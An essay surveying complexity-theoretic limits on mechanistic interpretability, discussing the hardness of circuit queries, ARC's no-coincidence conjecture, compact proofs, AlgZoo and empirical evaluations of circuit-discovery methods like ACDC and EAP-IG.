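The exact complexity class of a query affects which tools can help answer it. The local circuit query, for example, is NP-complete, so a researcher can translate it into a SAT formula and pass it to a solver, as Adolfi and colleagues suggest. This is practical for small networks, but for large ones the size of the formula becomes a problem because it has to reproduce the network's arithmetic. A network with a billion weights would need billions of variables, far more than the millions in large industrial formulas.

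The global query is Sigma-2-p-complete and has no such translation under standard conjectures, but a researcher could still use a solver repeatedly:

- Find a small circuit that works on a short list of inputs.
- Look for an input on which this circuit and the full network disagree.
- If there is one, add it to the list and start again. If there is none, the circuit is globally faithful.

A SAT solver can handle each step, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially. The procedure could still finish quickly if a few well-chosen inputs expose every bad circuit. The difference between the two classes is therefore a reason to expect global queries to be harder in practice, but we can't tell from it how hard they are for a given network.

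### How often can a heuristic be right?

Adolfi and colleagues cite a survey by Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012) to support the claim that people often underestimate the limits on heuristics for intractable problems. One such limit follows from a short argument about SAT. Suppose a fast heuristic gave wrong answers for at most 1,000 formulas of any given length. To find out whether a formula is satisfiable, we could write 2,001 different versions of it, all the same length, by adding easily satisfied clauses about unused variables. Every version has the same correct answer, and the heuristic would be wrong about at most 1,000, so a majority vote would always be right.

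The argument still works if the number of errors grows with the length of the formula, as long as it stays below some polynomial. So unless P = NP, no polynomial can bound the number of errors that a fast heuristic for SAT makes. The same is true of hard circuit queries, because a network can also have many versions that differ only in neurons that do nothing.

A heuristic can make this many errors and still be right on nearly all instances, and the theorem does not show where the errors are. They could all be in networks with useless neurons added by hand, or they could include every network that a company has trained. A high success rate over all possible networks does not rule out the second case, because trained networks are a vanishing fraction of the total.

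### What would count as evidence about trained networks

A hard problem can have easy special cases. SAT is NP-complete when clauses have three literals, but solvable in polynomial time when every clause has two. To prove that trained networks are hard to explain, a theorist would need a reduction that produces trained networks. For example, the theorist could turn a logical formula into a dataset and prove that ordinary training on it yields a network that encodes the formula.

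Even without special training, a capable language model comes close to being a trained network for which questions about inputs are hard in the worst case. Suppose a model can reliably check whether a given assignment satisfies a given formula. We could put a formula in the prompt and ask whether any assignment would make the model answer "yes". Answering this for every formula would amount to solving SAT. This doesn't prove anything about a particular model, because real models make mistakes and can only read prompts of limited length. But it suggests that training does not remove all the hard instances, since a model that follows instructions well can be given a hard puzzle in its prompt. The argument doesn't show whether the questions researchers ask about ordinary prompts are hard, or how hard it is to find circuits.

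Researchers could address the question about circuits more directly by training networks of increasing size on one task, using an exact solver to find the smallest circuit in each, and recording how the running time grows. If the running time grew exponentially with network size for several unrelated solvers, that would be good evidence that finding these circuits in trained networks is hard for known methods. If it grew slowly, the worst-case theorems would matter little for networks of that kind. Running the same solvers on untrained networks, and on networks constructed to encode a graph problem, would show whether training makes the search easier.

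The exact answers would also show how much larger the circuits found by existing heuristics are than the smallest ones. The main obstacle is that exact solvers may only finish on small networks, and results for a thousand neurons may not hold for a billion. Theorists have therefore also proposed conjectures about structured or typical networks that can be studied without solving each instance exactly.

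## Are there complexity questions that fit trained networks better?

Some theorists accept that worst-case theorems about hand-built networks are weak evidence about trained ones, and have started to look for better questions. The quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, asks what someone can learn from a network's weights in polynomial time that they couldn't learn by running the network. He expects that cryptography could hide some facts about a network's behaviour in its weights, so the worst-case answer may be disappointing. He also describes two more specific problems from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks mathematically.

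### The no-coincidence conjecture

Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that every digit appears equally often in π. If 3 turned out to make up 11% of the digits, they would expect to find a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this expectation the no-coincidence principle. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a conjecture about logical circuits. These are made of simple gates and are different from the circuits that researchers look for inside neural networks.

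A logical circuit is reversible if each of its gates is, so that no two inputs give the same output. Take a reversible circuit *C* with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. It has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, called the verifier, which reads *C* and a string of advice, such that:

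- if *C* has property *P*, some advice of polynomial length makes *V* accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random circuit should send each of them to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1 in 1,024, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance of none is about 10^−445. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has no such cases, because it turns ten final zeros into ten ones. The advice for this circuit could simply identify the NOT gates.

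Testing random inputs can't replace an explanation here. With *n* = 100, a typical random circuit has about 2^100 inputs that violate the property, but each test finds one with probability only 2^−100. ARC rejected an earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that output 1 on every input, partly because a verifier could have ignored the advice and tried a few random inputs instead.

The conjecture is about whether explanations exist, not how long they take to find. *V* is given the advice and only has to check it, just as one would check a proposed solution to an NP problem. Finding the advice could still take exponential time, so the conjecture is compatible with all the theorems showing that some explanations are hard to find.

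Without advice, checking the property is coNP-hard. Given a logical formula with *n* variables, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of *n* bits and flips the last block unless the first block satisfies the formula. An input ending in *n* zeros then gives an output ending in *n* zeros exactly when its first block satisfies the formula. So the circuit has property *P* exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

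If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. The 99% requirement makes it much weaker. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest in no discernible pattern. Only 2^n different cases matter, and the chance that none of them violates the property is about 37%. Some of these circuits have the property, possibly for no further reason, so *V* has to accept circuits of this kind. The advice is therefore a plausibility argument for the property rather than a proof.

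### What its truth or falsity would mean

It would also be an astonishing coincidence for a random network to be as accurate as a trained one. If the conjecture is true, this is some reason to hope that the trained network's accuracy has a short explanation that a computer could check. But people might not be able to find or understand the explanation. ARC does not look for explanations that people can understand, because it thinks it is unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

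If the conjecture is false, some logical circuits have the property without a short explanation that a computer could check. ARC writes that this might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction. That would be a large step, because the first condition covers every circuit with the property, including any designed to be inscrutable. The conjecture is still about the worst case in this respect, so trained networks could have short explanations even if it is false.

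Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture. He suspects that a network that satisfies such an unlikely condition might by default do so for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". The disagreement may last a long time. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, provided that random circuits almost never have the property. An outright disproof would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and so that P differs from NP. A disproof that relied on an unproved assumption, such as the security of some form of encryption, would be more realistic. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove it.

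Aaronson also describes a version about neural networks, which Paul Christiano raised while he was at ARC. It concerns a network that reads 2*n* bits and outputs *n* numbers. With random weights, each number should be negative about half the time, so about 2^n of the 2^(2n) inputs should make all of them negative. Aaronson suggests thinking of such an input as one that leads to catastrophe. The question is whether, when a network has no such input, there is a short, checkable explanation of why.

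Christiano's question only makes sense if random networks treat different inputs almost independently. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proves that wide random networks do so exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU is never negative, so its average is above zero, but subtracting a suitable constant fixes that. The result shows which random networks to ask about, but leaves the question open.

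### A short digest of training

Aaronson heard about the second problem from Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC. A network might be much easier to explain to someone who had the full record of its training, including the data and every random choice. That record can be far larger than the network, so the question is whether a short summary of it would be just as useful.

Training can be modeled as a polynomial-time function *f* that maps a training record *x* to a trained model *f*(*x*). The model is *n* bits long and the record is much longer, say *n*² bits. Some properties depend only on the model but may be quick to compute only if the record is also available. Is there always a digest of *x* that is quick to compute, is at most a fixed multiple of *n* bits long, and allows the same properties to be computed quickly?

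Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let *N* be the product of two large primes *p* and *q*, and let the "model" be the remainder when *b*^*x* is divided by *N*, for a suitable number *b*. The properties are the remainders when *c*^*x* is divided by *N*, for other numbers *c*. Anyone who knows *x*, or only the remainder when *x* is divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), can compute these properties quickly.

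Suppose *N* is 15, *b* is 2 and *x* is 1,000,003. Here (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 8, and dividing *x* by 8 leaves 3, which is the digest. It gives the model, because 2³ is 8, and the remainder of 7^*x*, because 7³ is 343, which leaves 13 when divided by 15. For large primes, though, nobody knows how to compute this digest, or any other short one that works, without first factoring *N*.

A quantum computer could factor *N*, so a commenter, Geoffroy Couteau, suggested a version based on encryption that should resist quantum computers. Aaronson replied that this version needs someone to create a secret key and keep it out of the training record, which is hard to make sense of as a description of training. A more basic weakness of both examples is that they replace training with an encryption function. They suggest that some functions have no usable digest, but gradient descent, the usual training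 method, might still have one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is betting that a network can be explained by watching its training. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes that for any training algorithm there is an "explaining" algorithm that watches it run, takes about as long, and builds up an explanation as training builds up structure in the weights. The explainer watches training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast method learns more from its code than from running it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a status report by an ARC researcher, argues that analysing finished weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled in this way, but that someone who had watched the structure form might still know what it was. The report also acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. An outside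 auditor who receives only the finished weights could not use the method.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it shortens

Compact proofs can test explanations that researchers already have. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small networks to prove that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without weakening the guarantee much.

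Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no perceptron block. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs was 99.92%. By inspecting the weights, Gross and colleagues found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copies whatever it attends to.

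The longest proof does not use this explanation and runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses the structure of the attention head to show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original sequence. For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the simpler sequences contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one of the other two. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume that each does as much damage as the worst of them.

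| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proofs are more useful for grading explanations than for showing that these models are accurate, which a few thousand random tests would show. Across 102 proof strategies, the shorter proofs tended to rely on more knowledge of the mechanism. Some proofs approximate attention as depending only on a number's size, and their guarantees were tighter for models where this approximation is more accurate. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the approximation's accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score explanations from any source for accuracy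 and simplicity together.

The main obstacle is that a proof has to assume the worst about any part of a network that nobody understands. In these transformers, several matrices multiplied together determine the attention, and a simple approximation of their product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't add up. If they are right, worst-case assumptions will remain a problem even in proofs about one particular trained network, and more so in deeper networks. They suggest replacing proofs with heuristic guarantees about what typically happens, an approach that ARC, the project's funder, had already proposed in 2022.

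### Beating random samples

ARC's current goal is to estimate a network's average output without relying on a random sample of inputs. This is close to the counting query, but allows some error. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable short explanation, a "mechanistic" method can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it means roughly that the method works from the network's structure and doesn't rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

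In an example from ARC, a network fails only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of failure is 10^−18. Random testing would need about 10^18 inputs to find a failure, but someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results.

This approach works well for some random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-layer perceptrons with random weights and random inputs. Its method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of activity in each layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron follows a standard bell curve, we can calculate without sampling that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For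 whole layers, the method tracks averages, how neurons vary together, and more complicated departures from a bell curve.

For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, although that many samples would usually contain no such event.

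These average-case results avoid the objection to worst-case theorems, but the average is over random weights, so the guarantees apply only before training begins. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights were no longer random. Earlier experiments on small trained transformers were also discouraging. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, methods that used the network's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but the best black-box methods did better still.

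### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

*AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. ARC counts a network as explained if it can estimate the network's accuracy mechanistically, and it compares this estimate with one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation.

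| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Estimate far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Estimate roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

The smallest network only has to find the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In four, the network is always right. In the other two, it compares the numbers using weights that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are nearly equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC could also use the analysis to build a perfect version by hand. After reading *x*0 and then *x*1, its two neurons contain ReLU(*x*1 − *x*0) and ReLU(*x*0 − *x*1), and whichever is active shows which number is smaller.

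Checking regions one by one does not scale, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead. It found that five of the 16 approximately compute quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest apart from one position. ARC used this to design by hand a larger network that is 99% accurate, but could not explain why the trained one is right 95.3% of the time. Most of the remaining neurons have many connections, and the errors in the approximations build up, much as they did in the compact proofs. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

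These tests are closer to practice than the no-coincidence conjecture, because they use trained networks and anyone can measure whether a new method improves on sampling. They also show that the approach is still far from working on language models, and not only because those models are larger. ARC's estimates and the compact proofs both need a precise description of the possible inputs, such as random numbers from a bell curve or all lists of four numbers. Nobody has such a description of what people type into a chatbot. ARC thinks it could learn about those inputs from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically, but it has spent very little time on the problem.

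ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand language models completely should first be able to understand networks this small. The argument is convincing if the goal is complete understanding, but many interpretability researchers want less. For example, the five neurons that ARC decoded are already enough to tell whether the 432-parameter network keeps track of the largest number so far.

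## Do hardness results explain why circuit-finding methods go wrong?

Researchers use fast heuristics to search for circuits in language models, but the circuits they find often fail to reproduce the model's behaviour, include parts that do nothing, or change when the researcher picks different examples. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their theorems explain these failures. If they are right, the theorems matter even to researchers who don't need worst-case guarantees, because better-designed heuristics would still have the same problems.

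### From hardness to failure

Their main example is automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC treats a model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components such as attention heads. It removes one edge at a time, and leaves the edge out if this changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold. For a graph with 30,000 edges, this takes about 30,000 tests, whereas testing every subset of edges would take 2^30,000.

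Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it cannot find the smallest circuit in every network unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues think it is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which work but have only one part that is known to be essential. They point out that such circuits can have the same faults that researchers observe:

- They may be unfaithful on new inputs, because the fast algorithm for finding them only covers known inputs.
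- They may be too large, because all their other parts could be superfluous.
- They may vary with the task and the method's settings.

This argument shows less than it may seem to, because the theorems are about the worst case and leave open whether ACDC succeeds on trained networks. A method can also fail on an easy problem. For example, a method that removes one neuron at a time gets stuck on the five-neuron network from the section on circuits, even though a computer can check all 32 subsets instantly. It gets stuck because it never tries removing several neurons together. The hardness theorems do show that no fast replacement can avoid such failures in every network.

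Hardness alone can't explain why a circuit is unfaithful on known inputs, either. The full network is always faithful, so a method can avoid unfaithful circuits by keeping more components, and it can check the result quickly. The search becomes hard only when the circuit also has to be small. ACDC can produce unfaithful circuits because its threshold lets each removal change the output slightly, and a thousand changes of 0.001 can add up to 1.

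Adolfi and colleagues also claim that the gap between local and global queries "partly explains" why some circuits pass tests on a dataset and fail elsewhere. The explanation is only partial because, if researchers ask only the local query, a circuit that works on 100 sentences may fail on the next one even when global queries are easy. Hardness explains why researchers can't simply switch to the global query.

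### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from earlier papers. Two were synthetic, meaning that researchers had built a known mechanism into the model. The other four came from trained transformers that continue a repeated phrase (induction), name the person who receives an object (indirect object identification, or IOI), complete a date range with a later year (greater-than), or fill in Python documentation (docstring). There were three strict tests:

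- **Equivalence:** on a random example, are the circuit and the full model about equally likely to outperform each other?
- **Independence:** without the circuit, is the rest of the model's performance unrelated to the full model's?
- **Minimality:** does removing any edge of the circuit usually matter more than removing a random extra edge?

The synthetic circuits met these standards. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. The circuits were still far better than chance. For example, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

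Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, without making either less faithful. These circuits were clearly too large, but hardness does not explain why, because a fast procedure was enough to find the superfluous edges. It measured the effect of removing each edge, then removed the least important ones first. Hardness may explain why nobody knows how much smaller the circuits could get. The results are also weak evidence about ACDC in particular, because Shi and colleagues describe all four circuits from trained models as manually discovered.

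One result does support Adolfi and colleagues. As Shi and colleagues removed more edges from GPT-2's IOI circuit, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Similarly, removing a second neuron from the five-neuron network restores its output. So the situation in which a one-at-a-time method can get stuck also occurs in GPT-2.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for inputs on which three of these circuits fail. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the signals on all other edges with signals from a second, "corrupted" input. They tested a million pairs of inputs per circuit and measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the model's, using a measure called KL divergence. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical, and large when the circuit considers the model's likely answers very unlikely.

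| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the IOI prompts, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The circuit did worst when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because other parts of the model become active in those contexts. The greater-than circuit did better, and its top answer matched the model's even on the ten worst pairs. This evaluation was harsher than the original ones. In the original IOI data, for example, the corrupted input differed only in the names, but here the place and object could differ too.

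These failures are weak evidence that the hardness of global queries is to blame. They occurred on prompts from the task's own templates, with only eight possible objects, and random sampling was enough to find them. Hardness matters for rare failures that sampling would miss. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 random pairs are enough to find, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the divergence for 99% of pairs. Researchers could have found most of these problems with little computation if they had looked beyond the average.

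### Did the search miss a better circuit?

The best evidence that a search has failed is a better circuit of the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran ACDC, EAP-IG (which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge) and two other fast methods 30 times each on several tasks, and adjusted every result to the size of the published circuit. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, or a valid later year for the greater-than task.

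| Task | Size | Published circuit | ACDC average | EAP-IG average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 edges | 99.0% | 94.7% | 98.1% |
| Greater-than | 235 edges | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Docstring | 24 edges | 34.0% | 36.0% | 34.5% |
| Acronyms | 8 attention heads | 87.7% | 85.5% | 83.0% |

On IOI, ACDC usually missed a better circuit that researchers had already found by hand. Such failures would be expected if finding good circuits is hard, but EAP-IG is also fast and nearly closes the gap. Geng and colleagues also tested ten small transformers with known, built-in mechanisms. On each one, EAP-IG's circuits averaged at least 99.7% agreement with the model, slightly better than most of the known circuits. So finding a good circuit was not a serious obstacle in those models, although learned mechanisms may be harder to find.

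The docstring results are harder to interpret. The published circuit agrees with the model only about a third of the time, and none of the four methods averages more than 38%. There may be a much better circuit with 24 edges that every method misses, or there may be no good circuit that small, in which case a perfect search would do no better.

### More than one right answer

Disagreement between methods, which researchers often treat as a sign of error, can arise even when each method finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each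 circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

An exhaustive search doesn't miss anything, so hardness can't be the reason for this ambiguity. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so a large model that does many things might have fewer explanations for each than these results suggest.

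Some of the 85 circuits have unnecessary parts, so the count does not show how many tie for the smallest. But ties can happen in the majority model on (1,1,1), where any one of the three hidden neurons is enough. Three perfect methods could return three circuits with no hidden neuron in common, so disagreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them failed.

### Too few examples, or too many kinds

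A circuit can also change because the examples change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 on individual IOI prompts, without approximation or search. The effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. An edge's average importance therefore depends on which prompts the researcher uses, and a small change in that average can move the edge into or out of the circuit. The fast methods add their own errors to this variation.

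Some of the variation comes from wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and they overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. If a model handles different wordings with different circuits, there may be no single small circuit for agreement to find, however much computing power is available.

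More data would not fix that problem, but better methods can reduce other kinds of instability. Wu and colleagues also developed a more accurate way to score edges that is as efficient as EAP-IG. Across new random samples of sentences from the same template, the circuits this method found overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead run an existing method on many random subsets of the examples and combine the results by vote. In their main tests on images, each run leaves out about 60% of the images, and a component stays in the circuit only if more than about 95% of 1,000 runs select it. With these settings, adding, removing or swapping any one image provably cannot change the decision about a component that passes the vote, with 99.9% confidence. Because the runs share most of their computation, the procedure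 takes only about 2.4 times as long as one run of the original method.

The resulting circuits were also smaller. On the greater-than task, EAP-IG needed 4% of GPT-2's edges to answer every prompt correctly, and the voting version needed 1%. On ordinary photographs, the best circuits without voting kept 70% of an image classifier's components and were 83% accurate, while the best with voting kept 34% and were 95% accurate. If 2.4 times the computation makes circuits this much smaller and more stable, hardness did not make them large and unstable. But Anani and colleagues did not test ACDC, so ACDC's results may not improve as much.

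Their accuracy figures are also easy to misread. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the circuits from the voting method were right 94% of the time, but a faithful circuit would have reproduced the classifier's mistakes. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, such as crocodiles, so a circuit that labelled every picture a crocodile would have scored 100%. The voting method makes circuits more stable, but they can still misrepresent what the model does.

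### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Circuit-finding methods use a score to choose between circuits, and that score may be wrong. It usually measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced with other signals. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits that had the same size and came from the same method. On the four tasks in the table above, the circuit with the better score gave worse answers on new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method (21% for ACDC).

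Most of these mistakes had small consequences. For ACDC, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 0.87 percentage points. With 100 test prompts and three sets of replacement signals for each, that is about three answers in 300, so chance could account for some of the reversals. The gap was much larger when Geng and colleagues swapped some edges of the published greater-than circuit for edges outside it, compared the resulting versions, and used zeros as the replacement signals. The score then ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, and that circuit was worse by an average of 26 points.

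They think the replacement signals cause the problem, because these give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates unusual inputs, not because it does what the model does. To test this, they took 100 clear reversals and restored some of the model's original signals. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals whose restoration made the better circuit outscore the worse one, on new prompts as well.

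More computing power would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because an exact search would find the circuit with the best possible score even if that score came from the replacement signals. Geng and colleagues' own standard is also imperfect. They compare answers while replacing signals outside the circuit, but a circuit can give the right answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

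A score can also make a reasonable circuit look very bad. Researchers often change an input, measure how much the circuit's output moves, and divide this by how much the full model's output moves, so a perfect score is 1. If the model's output moves by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the score is 5, which is far from perfect, although the two changes differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues, who studied the sentence templates, conclude that extremely poor scores on individual examples often come from this definition rather than from a bad circuit.

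### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Ambiguous circuits, unrepresentative examples and misleading scores would all cause trouble even if researchers had unlimited computing power. To find out how much trouble comes from the search itself, researchers could compare fast methods with an exact search on small trained networks. This is feasible for a network with, say, 20 hidden neurons and ten yes-or-no inputs. Researchers could then run ACDC and other methods on the same network and look for several patterns:

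- If ACDC returns 12 neurons when five would do, its search has failed.
- If the exact search returns different circuits for different samples of inputs, the samples are too small or too varied.
- If several circuits tie for the smallest, methods can disagree without any of them being wrong.
- If the circuit with the best score reproduces the network's behaviour less well than another of the same size, the score is at fault.

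Several of these could be true at once, and the experiment would show how much each contributes. The XOR network would be a convenient place to start because Méloux and colleagues have already tested all of its circuits.

A fast method's failure on such a small network would not yet be evidence of hardness, since the exact search finished. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison on larger networks and include the best fast methods. If the results of all these methods got further from the exact answer as the networks grew, hardness would be a likely explanation. If EAP-IG stayed close to the exact answer and ACDC did not, the failure would be due to ACDC itself.

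## Have the theorems led to better circuit-finding methods?

The theorems could still help researchers design better methods, even if hardness explains few of the failures of existing ones. The clearest candidate is the method in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026). It combines neural network verification with two ideas from Adolfi and colleagues: quasi-minimal circuits and the binary search that finds them. Katz and Bassan had already proved several of the complexity results about explaining decisions by inputs.

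### Checking a circuit on a whole region

Most circuit-finding methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs, but a circuit that passes can still be wrong on inputs very close to the sample. Suppose a network takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(10*y* − 1). On the input (1, 0.1), the second neuron outputs 0, so a circuit without it matches the network exactly. But if *y* rises to 0.15, the second neuron outputs 0.5, and the circuit's output is too low by 0.5.

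Hadad and colleagues want a guarantee for every input in a region around the known ones. They call a circuit input-robust if, for every input *z* in the region,

|circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)| ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. With δ = 0.2, the circuit in the example is input-robust if each number can change by up to 0.01, because the error is then at most 0.1. It is not if each can change by 0.05.

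Verifiers normally check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the original network and a modified copy into one larger network. In the copy, every component outside the circuit is fixed at a value such as 0. Both parts receive the same input, and the verifier searches the region for an input on which their outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that there is none, the circuit is certified.

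A second guarantee, patching robustness, covers any activity the removed components have in the full network on inputs from a region, rather than a single fixed value. The check runs the circuit on a known input and the full network on a second input, which the verifier can vary. The removed components take their activities from the full network. A three-branch version checks both guarantees at once.

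### Four grades of minimality

The next question is how small a certified circuit has to be. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, and illustrate them with a network of six components that reads two bits, *x*1 and *x*2:

- v1 outputs *x*2
- v2 and v3 both output *x*1
- v4 and v5 both output *x*1 XOR *x*2
- v6 always outputs 0.

The network combines all six by XOR, so it outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two pairs cancel out, which leaves *x*2. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs *x*2 on all four possible inputs.

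| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | v1 to v6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The full network is only quasi-minimal because v6 does nothing. (The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v1 to v5, but removing any one of the five breaks it, so it is also locally minimal.) In the circuit of v1, v2 and v3, removing v2 or v3 alone changes the output, but removing both does not. The circuit of v2 and v4 fails if either is removed, but it is still one component larger than necessary.

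Hadad and colleagues add a grade, local minimality, to those Adolfi and colleagues used. The name comes from optimization, where a local optimum is a solution that no small change can improve.

### How many tests each search needs

The binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs about log2(*n*) tests for *n* components. A greedy search that tries to remove each component once needs *n* tests. Repeating the greedy pass until no single component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but can take up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tests. For a network with 72 components, the three methods need about 7, 72 and up to 2,628 tests, respectively.

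Hadad and colleagues allow the verifier up to 45 seconds per test. If every test took that long, the three searches would take about five minutes, 54 minutes and 33 hours. The difference would hardly matter if a test only meant running the network on a few examples.

Even the slowest of these searches can miss a much smaller circuit. If it starts with v1 in the XOR network, it removes only v6, because removing any one of v1 to v5 changes the output. Further passes remove nothing more, so the search ends with five components when one is enough.

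Greedy search always finds a subset-minimal circuit in a single pass if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit included a component *c* but contained a smaller faithful circuit without it. When the search tested *c*, the other components still present included that whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they were faithful without *c*, and the search would have removed it. The XOR network is not monotonic, since v1 is faithful alone but v1 and v2 together are not.

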